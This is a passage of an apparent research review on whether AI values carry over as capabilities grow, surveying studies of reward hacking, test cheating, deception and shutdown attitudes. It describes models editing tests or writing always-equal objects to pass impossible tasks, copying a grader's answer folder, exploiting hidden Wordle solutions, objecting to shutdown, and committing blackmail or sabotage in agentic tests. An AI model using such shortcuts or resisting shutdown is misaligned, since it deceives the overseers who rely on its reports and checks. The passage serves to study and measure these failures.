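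A model's ability on one of these scales is the level at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. This score doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test, whereas estimates from item response theory can shift when researchers add new models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the rubric ratings predicted success better than embeddings did.

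One of the 18 scales, volume, is based on the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. Zhou and colleagues rate it separately because ten easy sums in one exercise take longer and allow more mistakes than one sum, without requiring better arithmetic. Their rubrics cover only text questions, so a study of agents would need new ones, such as one for searching a file system.

The checkpoint's own pass rate is the best starting point for measuring capability distance, because it comes from the model whose conduct the graders corrected. If that rate is zero, item response theory or a rubric can indicate how far the task exceeded the model's ability.

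### Attempted and completed violations

A difficulty scale is of little use if the score for conduct also depends on ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that scores on tests of tendencies often mix tendency with ability when situations vary in difficulty. They avoided this by using only easy questions, but a study of capability distance can't do the same because some of its tasks must be hard for the earlier model.

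Suppose a weak model tries to get round an access restriction in 20% of tasks, and a strong model tries in 5%:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Tasks with a completed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Strong | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The strong model attempts a quarter as many violations but completes 20 times as many. An evaluator who counts only completed violations will conclude that the strong model's values are worse, and one who counts only attempts will miss the increase in harm. To keep completed violations at 0.2%, the strong model would have to attempt violations in no more than 0.25% of tasks.

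The attempt rate also depends partly on ability, since a model has to notice a forbidden route before it can choose it. If the weak model notices one in only 25% of tasks and attempts it in 20% of all tasks, it makes the attempt 80% of the time when it notices a route. If the strong model always notices one and attempts it in 5% of tasks, its rate is 5% by either measure. The strong model's attempt rate is then sixteen times lower when counted only over tasks where a route was noticed, but four times lower when counted over all tasks.

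Ability can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the strong model finds a permitted way to finish 90% of the tasks and attempts a violation in half of the rest. Its violation rate across all tasks is then only 5%, even though it attempts a violation half the time when it finds no permitted way to finish. Evaluators should therefore report misuse per decision point, meaning a run in which the model has noticed a forbidden route and found no permitted way to finish the task.

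Evaluators also need a definition of an attempted violation that doesn't depend on success. One workable rule is to count an action as an attempt if the model had been told of the restriction and the action would have broken that restriction if it had worked. Skilful violations are harder to spot than clumsy ones, so graders who rely on visible trouble will undercount the stronger model's violations. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently, which can distort the count.

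For short questions, the battery by Romero and colleagues includes a check on ability. Each item offers an option that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the tendency under study, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. A model that often picks the last of these probably doesn't understand the questions.

Items that measure a tendency precisely are hard to write. Each item has an intended range of strengths of the tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a model should choose correctly. When GPT-5.1 judged these ranges from the rubrics alone, it matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

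### Consistency across runs and tasks

Two models with the same attempt rate can differ in how predictable they are. Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

We can apply a squared-error version of this to conduct by scoring each run 1 if the model attempts a violation and 0 if it doesn't. If the model attempts a violation with probability p on a task, bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Averaging bias² and variance separately over the tasks before taking the ratio gives one figure for the whole set.

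Suppose one model makes an attempt in 20% of runs on every task. Its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. A second model always makes an attempt on one task in five and never on the others, so its attempt rate is also 20%, but its error-incoherence is zero. Developers can look for what the second model's bad tasks have in common and train the model on it. The first model might fail on any task, so it needs a different remedy, such as a check on every action. Evaluators need repeated runs to tell these cases apart, and Hägele and colleagues usually use at least 30 per question.

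### A study that separates the two distances

Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate the effect of capability distance, because developers usually change the data, the value training and the abilities together. A controlled study would withhold an ability until after value training.

For example, researchers could invent two file formats, K and L, that appear nowhere in the pretraining data. Half of the models would learn to read K before value training and L afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse. They would learn from harmless files, such as recipes, so that they learn nothing about restricted access in the process.

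All the models go through the same value training, with tasks like the sales report. In that task, the database is locked, and a folder contains its password in one of the two formats. A model that can read the format has to decide whether to use the password, and graders correct its choice. A model that can't read it reports that it is stuck, and graders approve.

The researchers then test every model on both formats, with matched prompts. For a model that learned K first, a password in K is close to value training and one in L is far from it. The input distance is the same, because the model saw requests and files of both kinds throughout value training. Any general weakening of its values since then should affect both formats equally. The other half of the models learned L first, which cancels out any difference in difficulty between K and L.

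The same choice should appear at several levels of difficulty. For example, a password might be in the first file, in a file that another one mentions, or split among three files. To rate the difficulty of each version without involving values, researchers can replace the password with a harmless serial number and ask the models to find it.

Comparing checkpoints from the later format lessons can also show whether a model's choices change as its reading accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. The model will reach more decision points as it improves, so total misuse can rise even if misuse per decision point stays constant. If misuse per decision point rises too, the model is choosing differently.

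To vary input distance as well, the researchers write some requests in a form that value training never contained, such as an entry in a ship's log. Suppose the models use the password at these shares of decision points:

| | Format learned before value training | Format learned after value training |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar request** | 2% | 12% |
| **Unfamiliar request** | 6% | 16% |

Capability distance raises misuse by 10 percentage points when the request is familiar, and input distance raises it by 4 when the format was learned early. Together they raise it by 14 points, the sum of the two, so neither distance increases the effect of the other. If the last figure were 40% instead of 16%, the distances would reinforce each other, and tests that varied only one of them would miss most of the problem. If the two columns were equal, values would have carried over to the new ability, as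 Millidge would expect.

With 200 decision points in each cell, the 10-point effect is about four times its standard error of 2.5 points. The estimate of whether the distances reinforce each other is less precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, so an extra effect below about 8 points could easily be chance. Researchers would also have to train several models in each order, since thousands of runs of one model don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

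Another group of models could learn both formats before value training but encounter only K during it. How they behave with L would show whether an ability that a model had but did not use during value training is as risky as one it lacked. But reading a file format is a narrow skill, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence about a broad rise in ability.

### Aligned-PAC and the misalignment gap

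Any study covers only some of the requirements people have for a model. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a theory, Aligned-PAC, of when a model that meets some requirements will also meet others. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical framework for working out how many examples a learner needs.

In this framework, a requirement consists of a loss (a score for bad behaviour), a distribution of examples and a maximum acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement could be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. Once a model meets a requirement, further improvement on it doesn't count, so smooth ordinary driving can't make up for collisions. The designers can also weight dangerous situations heavily, however rare they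 are on real roads.

Let r_t(h) be the average loss of model h on requirement t, and τ_t the threshold, both between 0 and 1. The model's risk on a collection Q of requirements is

R(h; Q) = average over t in Q of (max{r_t(h) − τ_t, 0})².

If T is the whole population of requirements and T_tr the set used in training, the misalignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr).

If a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.4 on 10% of the population, its gap is 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that does equally badly on both collections has a gap of zero.

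The basic validation theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua says how much testing it takes to estimate the gap. Testers draw N requirements at random from the population and N from the training set, try the model on k fresh examples of each, and subtract one average risk from the other. If

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ.

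For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 3,506 requirements from the population and about 70,000 examples in total. An ε of 0.1 is too coarse to detect a gap of 0.016, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 70 million examples. With a better estimator, the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

Certifying that serious violations are rare takes far fewer examples. Testers can draw 120 requirements, try 35 examples of each, for a total of 4,200, and accept the model only if it passes every requirement. Another of the theorems shows that a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of the population has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. However, a good model may sometimes fail by chance.

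### Does the guarantee cover an abler successor?

These guarantees hold for a model of any ability, provided that developers freeze the model before they evaluate it. If they use the results to change the model or to choose among several models, they need fresh tests or an analysis that accounts for the selection. A successor is a different model, so its predecessor's certificate doesn't cover it.

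The locked database example shows how badly the old certificate could mislead. Suppose a requirement limits password misuse to 1% of runs on sales requests. Even if the earlier assistant uses every password it finds, it passes, because it finds one in only 0.1% of runs. With the same requirement, examples and threshold, a later assistant that also uses every password it finds fails, because it finds one in 40% of runs and so exceeds the limit by 39 percentage points.

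A developer can limit how much of the guarantee is lost by measuring how much the two models differ. For losses between 0 and 1, the successor's average loss can exceed its predecessor's by at most the total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any set of trajectories. Here that distance is at least 0.399, so the bound doesn't rule out that misuse occurs in nearly every run where the later assistant finds the password.

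Better requirements could expose the problem before the successor exists. If some examples begin with the password already on the screen, an earlier assistant that uses every password will fail them. An assistant that passes may still treat a password it finds differently from one it is given.

The successor still needs its own tests, because its choices may differ. It may also find routes that the requirements don't cover because nobody thought of them. Every guarantee in Aligned-PAC is relative to the population of requirements the designers chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to make that population represent what people want, and when training on some requirements will produce success on the rest.

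## Whether values hold when one model faces harder tasks

Researchers can avoid the difficulties of comparing different models by giving a single model increasingly hard tasks. Suppose an assistant obeys a rule against using a password when a sales report is easy to finish, but breaks the rule when the report is hard. It may care less about the rule when the task is difficult. Or it may care just as much, but run out of permitted ways to finish more often and so be tempted more often. It may also lose track of the rule during a long run, which would be an error and little evidence about its values.

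### Consistent and inconsistent failure

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They answer with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. Their main version for multiple-choice questions splits the average error into two parts:

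error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)].

Here y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the model's probabilities in one run, and f̄ is their average over runs (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). The first part is the bias and the second is the variance. A squared-error version gives similar results and is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in half its runs. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 if it picks the same wrong option in all the other runs, and about 0.67 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options.

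Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, fixing real software, and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned on average about a question, or the more actions it took on a task, the more incoherent its errors were. Question difficulty can't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also much less consistent than shorter ones.

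A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is already struggling, rather than the cause. Averaging several answers also helped, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent can't do this with most actions, such as deleting a folder, because each attempt has real effects.

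Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Enlarging the networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum before they could reach it reliably.

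### Why incoherence is hard to read as a sign of values

On most of these tasks, such as chemistry questions, a wrong answer is simply an error. The AI-risk questions come closer to values. One asks how the model feels about being disconnected, and Sonnet 4 switched between accepting this and objecting in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable. When they removed the answer options, the models' free-form answers generally varied more in meaning as reasoning grew longer. Their multiple-choice plots omit the sets of questions without a noticeable trend, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

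Rising incoherence also doesn't reveal whether the answers became safer. Suppose that after brief reasoning a model always gives the unsafe answer to one question and never to another. By the squared-error version of the measure, its error-incoherence is zero, and half its answers are unsafe:

| | Unsafe answers, question 1 | Unsafe answers, question 2 | Average | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
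| Brief reasoning | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Long reasoning, safer model | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Long reasoning, less safe model | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.17 |

Error-incoherence rises in both of the lower rows, although the model becomes safer in one and less safe in the other.

RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error that comes from variance also doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent even though it rarely fails. He thinks the networks in the imitation experiment had large biases because they lacked ability, so their results are little evidence about an AI that can do what people want but prefers something else. He also accuses the paper of emphasising the few results in which larger models were less coherent.

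Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, conceded that an accompanying blog post was sloppy, and the team revised it. He defended the paper, arguing that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent and that the effect of longer tasks is extremely robust. He also disputed the charge that the paper doesn't account for AIs that scheme, saying that a schemer would consistently cause an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. This is true once the schemer acts, but one that answers every test question correctly makes no errors to measure, so this method can't detect it during testing.

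The dispute bears on Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. One commenter on RobertM's critique argued that a highly capable AI with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, because it is able to achieve that goal. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. Another replied that skilled agents often vary their actions on purpose, as good players do in games where being predictable is a disadvantage. The evidence is weak in any case, because nearly all of it comes from questions the models were trying to answer correctly.

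*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the comparison between long and short attempts. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. This explanation would not be very reassuring if it also applied to conduct, because a model that reasons briefly may find support only for leaving the password alone, while one that reasons at length can find reasons for using it.

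### Longer reasoning about shutdown

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct measure, the share of unsafe answers. The researchers gave models different reasoning budgets for the same questions about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. That share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

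With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people, though it also expressed uncertainty about whether this preference was real or simulated.

Longer reasoning changed what this model said it preferred, but the questions were no harder than before, and a statement about shutdown is not an attempt to prevent it. Temptation can't explain the change, because the model had no task to complete and nothing to gain by objecting. The questions also had no correct answer that it could have failed to work out. Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because its trends were clear, while most of the other fourteen sets showed flat or noisy results.

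The paper's other experiments suggest a less dramatic explanation. In one, the researchers asked models how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and surrounded the question with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, it kept returning to the irrelevant details and its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%. Extra reasoning about shutdown may similarly have led Sonnet 4 to elaborate on whatever feelings the question suggested.

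### When honest success is impossible

Researchers can measure how often a model cheats by giving it tasks it cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two collections of programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a model might be told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. Any program that passes must break the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

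The prompt in the main experiment told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the realistic software tasks in which a single expected result had been changed. In another version, which added a test that contradicted an existing one, it cheated on 54%. Some models edited the tests. Others cheated in more inventive ways, such as writing an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with.

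GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained programming problems with one altered result. Its higher rate on the software tasks may not be an effect of difficulty, since both kinds of task were impossible. The software tasks also involved many files and more tools, which gave the model more ways to cheat.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strict one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. One of the loose prompts told the models to pass all tests, so some may have thought the user wanted them to cheat. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that asked only for a function matching the specification and told them not to modify the tests.

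Zhong and colleagues then gave the models an accepted alternative to cheating, which was to request human help. On the contradictory software tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Neither model's weights had changed, so much of the cheating must have depended on having no accepted way to stop. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, although that model had cheated about as often as GPT-5, so the lack of an accepted way to stop explains less of its cheating.

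A model that always responds to temptation in the same way will still cheat more on harder tasks, because it will more often fail to find an honest solution. Suppose it cheats in 54% of the runs in which it finds no honest solution, and never otherwise. It will then cheat in 2.7% of runs on tasks it can solve honestly 95% of the time, and in about 32% of runs on tasks it can solve honestly only 40% of the time.

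*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, provides only weak evidence against this account. Judges classified 57.1% of submissions as cheating overall, but only 16.3% on a task whose data contained nothing to learn from, where temptation should have been strongest. Agents often read the hidden answers in that task too, but the judges were told not to count this as cheating if the final program didn't exploit the answers and performed near chance on new data. The low rate is therefore a poor measure of how the agents responded to temptation.

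### The same shortcut beside harder work

A better test of difficulty keeps the shortcuts the same and makes the task harder to do honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing server logs, each in a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had more data, misleading files, and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available shortcuts stayed the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

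All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard versions. If rises and falls were equally likely, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 times. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8%, which would not be statistically significant by itself.

Harder tasks also need more steps, which gives a model more opportunities to take a shortcut. The last column of the table shows the expected shortcut rate on the hard versions if each model had the same small chance of taking a shortcut at every tool call and the number of calls rose from 12 to 23.

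| Model | Standard version | Hard version | Expected from longer work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Longer runs alone could explain the whole increase for the three models with the highest rates. The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o rose by much more than longer runs would explain, so difficulty seems to have made each step riskier for them. This calculation is rough because the call counts combine different models and a run that takes a shortcut needs fewer calls. The rates for those two models are also low enough that chance could considerably affect the comparison.

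Thaman attributes the rise to the difference in effort between honest and dishonest solutions. In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. It noticed a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. Across all models, closing off such shortcuts cut their use from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So the models often took shortcuts to avoid work they could have done, which is a weaker temptation than facing an impossible task. The instructions didn't forbid opening the folder, though, so it is debatable whether o3 broke a rule.

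The models' own reasoning partly supports this explanation. Among models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of the runs with a shortcut included an explicit justification, usually that it was more efficient or practical. But such reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) studied cases where a cue in the prompt had influenced a model's answer to a general-knowledge question. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chua and Evans didn't compare easy questions with hard ones, so their results can't show whether models leave out such influences more often as tasks get harder.

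### Games with a hidden solution

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in three puzzles. They placed a file with the solution among the files a model could open, and planted a bug in each game's code that made cheating possible. They tested five models at five levels of difficulty, which they raised by, for example, allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most combinations of model and game, cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

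Longer work can't explain a higher rate on harder versions of Wordle, because they allow fewer guesses. But each rate comes from only ten games, so a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The prompts also didn't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open one out of curiosity or exploit the bug by accident.

They also tried to increase the pressure by telling the model in some games that it would be replaced if it lost. This made little difference to how often models cheated, and Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in every model but did not eliminate it. Models also cheated less when the shortcut was harder to exploit, which fits Thaman's explanation that models compare the effort of the shortcut with that of the honest route. Making the honest route harder seems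 to affect cheating more than telling a model how much depends on winning.

In another experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. A model that has found the file once no longer has to search for it, so it could keep cheating because cheating has become easier or because it has become lastingly more willing to cheat. Researchers could test which explanation is right by moving the file after each game.

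### Telling deception from error

A dishonest answer is much harder to tell from a mistaken one when the question has no planted shortcut. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks models questions that give them no obvious reason to lie, and makes the questions harder by increasing a parameter n. It scores deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately. Both scores rose with n in all the models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hardest questions, weaker models' scores fell again because those models started guessing.

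The paper takes the close correlation between the two scores as evidence of strategy rather than simple error, but a consistent mistake could produce the same pattern. A model that can no longer work through a large question may fall back on a habit, such as assuming that an unstated link exists, which would push its answers in the same direction every time. The paper also asked each question in a logically reversed form to cancel any general preference for one answer, but that would not remove a habit like this. The result is compatible with dishonesty but doesn't establish it.

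The essay *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to recognise errors of memory but reports no results. Evaluators would rerun a case in which an agent did harm, repeating the relevant rule or warning just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the rule. They could also give the agent a way to ask for more information, in case it acted badly because it hadn't checked. If the harm persists after both changes, that is better evidence of a problem with the agent's values. In the locked-data case, evaluators could test for a memory error by reminding the assistant that it has no permission to use the password, though the reminder might also make it suspect a test.

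### Hard tasks and new abilities

None of these studies shows which abilities a model gained after its value training. A task can be hard and still be close to that training. Suppose an assistant already succeeded at analysing large logs 40% of the time when graders were correcting its conduct. The task is still hard for the assistant, but the task's capability distance may be zero. Reading a file format may be easy for a model but far from its value training if it learned to do so afterwards.

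A harder task also increases a fixed model's temptation to cheat because honest success becomes less likely, while a gain in capability has the opposite effect on the same task. If the invented model's honest success rate rose from 40% to 95%, and it still cheated in 54% of the cases where it would otherwise fail honestly, its overall cheating rate would fall from 32% to 2.7%.

But greater ability also makes shortcuts easier to find and use, and Roth and colleagues found that easier shortcuts increase cheating. Even if a model's values never change, whether it cheats more overall as it becomes more capable depends on which improves faster, its skill at completing tasks honestly or its skill at finding and using shortcuts. Thaman's tasks could help separate these effects if a developer ran them on the saved checkpoint from value training. The developer could then compare cheating on hard tasks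 that this checkpoint could already complete with cheating on those that only the finished model can complete, counting only runs where the model had noticed the shortcut.

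## Whether values trained on simple tasks carry over to agents and long tasks

Developers train models to behave well mostly on short exchanges, which people can grade quickly, but users increasingly give models work that takes hundreds of steps. A model that behaves well on easy tasks can still misbehave on harder ones, so it matters how far good conduct learned on simple tasks extends. Researchers studied the same question about abilities first, and their early results were encouraging.

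### From easy problems to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured the share of the possible improvement that easy training achieved:

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

The share is the accuracy gained by training on easy questions divided by the accuracy gained by training on hard ones, with both gains measured on hard questions. If a model scores 50% without either kind of training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the share is 80%. It was usually between 70 and 100% for science questions, trivia and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and that this works at any level of difficulty.

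Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak teacher instead of easy questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers, including the mistakes, of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it achieved when trained on correct answers. Changing the training to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

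Later work found that training carries over less widely. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of models to sort questions into ten groups by difficulty, then trained models on one group at a time. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on, and on distant groups they sometimes did worse than before training. Human measures such as school grade, on which Hase and colleagues mostly relied, corresponded poorly to what the models found hard, so a college question may be little harder for a model than a school question.

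Even if abilities transferred perfectly from easy to hard tasks, values might not. Easy and hard sums have the same standard of correctness, but good conduct on an easy task can fit several standards, as in the locked-data example. Drawing out what a model has already learned also helps less with conduct than with abilities, because the model has learned how swindlers behave too.

Burns and colleagues got particularly poor results on reward modelling, which means predicting the responses that people prefer. This is the closest of their tasks to values, so the result counts slightly against Millidge's thesis that values generalise further than abilities. But a model might act well or badly no matter how accurately it predicts preferences.

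### Good answers in chat, bad conduct with tools

In the clearest failure of transfer, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied standard RLHF to a model that was already misaligned. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. The network was the same in both tests, so the failure can't be due to an ability it gained after the RLHF. The agentic tasks looked different from chat, and they also used abilities that RLHF on conversations rarely exercises.

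Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare questionnaires with agents' work in terms of inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. Some of the differences are in format. A questionnaire might state in one sentence that a safer version will replace the model tomorrow, while an agent would have to infer this from an email that arrives along with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Other differences are in ability. An agent may plan, remember, learn from the results of its actions, and combine steps that look harmless into something harmful. Most value training differs from agents' work in the same ways, so the two authors doubt that a model will still behave well once tools and software are added to it. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, and most of it changes format and ability together.

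An Anthropic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools. They kept the user messages from such training tasks but added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the request, along with more varied system prompts. When training included some of these modified tasks, the model improved faster on tests that tempt an agent to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

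The model had no reason to use the tools, so it was not practising a new skill. Format must therefore explain at least part of the gap between chat and agents. The effect was small, however, so there may be other causes too. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude. The name doesn't make the task easier, so ability can't explain this difference either.

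### Dilemmas described in words

Better training data can improve how agents behave even if it contains no examples of agents working. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that could already reason and use tools, and a written statement of how the model should behave. The model wrote 14,274 training prompts, each describing a dilemma in a single message. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent had authorisation. The model then judged its own responses against the statement and a checklist for each dilemma, and was trained on the best ones.

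Zhang and colleagues tested the result on tasks with many steps. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests with tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. It stayed at about 77 on harmless tasks that need the same tools, so the drop did not come from a loss of skill with tools. Agentic Misalignment gives an email agent that faces replacement a chance to commit blackmail, leak secrets or cause a death. The average rate of such actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

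The model also did better than baselines trained on prompts it had written without the statement or the checklists. Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written rules, reduced the rate on Agentic Misalignment to 11.6%. STAR-1, a curated set of safety examples with answers from a stronger model, reduced the rate to 27.2%.

The tests had a very different format from the training but required little new ability. To blackmail someone by email, a model has to read some messages, spot a secret and write a threat, and Qwen could do all of this before the training began. Qwen already had skill with tools that the training didn't use, so the result isn't evidence about abilities the model lacked at the time.

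One ability did matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and repeated the test:

| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Without reasoning | 84.0% | 38.4% |

The improvement is 75 percentage points with reasoning and 46 without, so about three-fifths of it remains when the model doesn't reason. Much of the rest seems to depend on the model working out what its principles require in an unfamiliar situation. A model that reasons better might therefore behave better, provided it uses its reasoning for this purpose. But longer reasoning had made Claude Sonnet 4 less accepting of shutdown. Another possible explanation is that the model recognizes it is being tested, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

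Kutasov and colleagues had similar success training on conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. They first tried about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in such transcripts also reasoned about its values, 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%. The advice conversations achieved the same rate with three million tokens, although the AI in them faced no temptation itself. When the advice conversations were prepared without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

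The quality of the explanations therefore mattered more than how closely the training resembled the test. Close resemblance can even mislead evaluators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never committed blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

### From health advice to programming

The training and test dilemmas in the SIGMA experiment had similar themes. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, instead tests transfer between unrelated subjects. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with them. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual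 data alone.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests and significantly worse on three. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points across all 53 tests, but only 3.6 points on the 16 based on real usage. Rewarding the same conversations for general helpfulness produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from what the training rewarded rather than from the topics. The added conversations also produced a better result than the documents about aligned behaviour in OpenAI's midtraining study.

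Another version was trained only on conversations about health, and it still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these tests, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That test uses programming tasks with no honest solution, so better programming skill can't explain the rise. Skill might reduce cheating on ordinary tasks, and the model trained on conversations from all subjects did solve more problems than the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software work (30.5% against 23.4%).

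That model also deceived less in tasks with tools, although the added conversations had not trained how it behaves with tools. Part of the change came from caution, since its refusal rate on this test rose by 16 points. When neither model refused, it still scored about seven points higher than the baseline.

These are large changes of subject and format. But the other 95% of the data trained programming and other skills during the same run, so the model's values did not have to carry over to abilities it learned later. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a programming test and a health conversation may both depend on one tendency towards honesty. If so, the tests are closer to the training than they appear, which would be good news about how models represent values.

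### When breaking a rule pays

Training on tasks can improve a model's work and damage its conduct at the same time. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in workplace tasks with stated rules. In one task, the agent completes jobs using its own computation and an allowance of requests to an outside service. It can finish the basic task within the allowance, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, and extra requests get more real work done.

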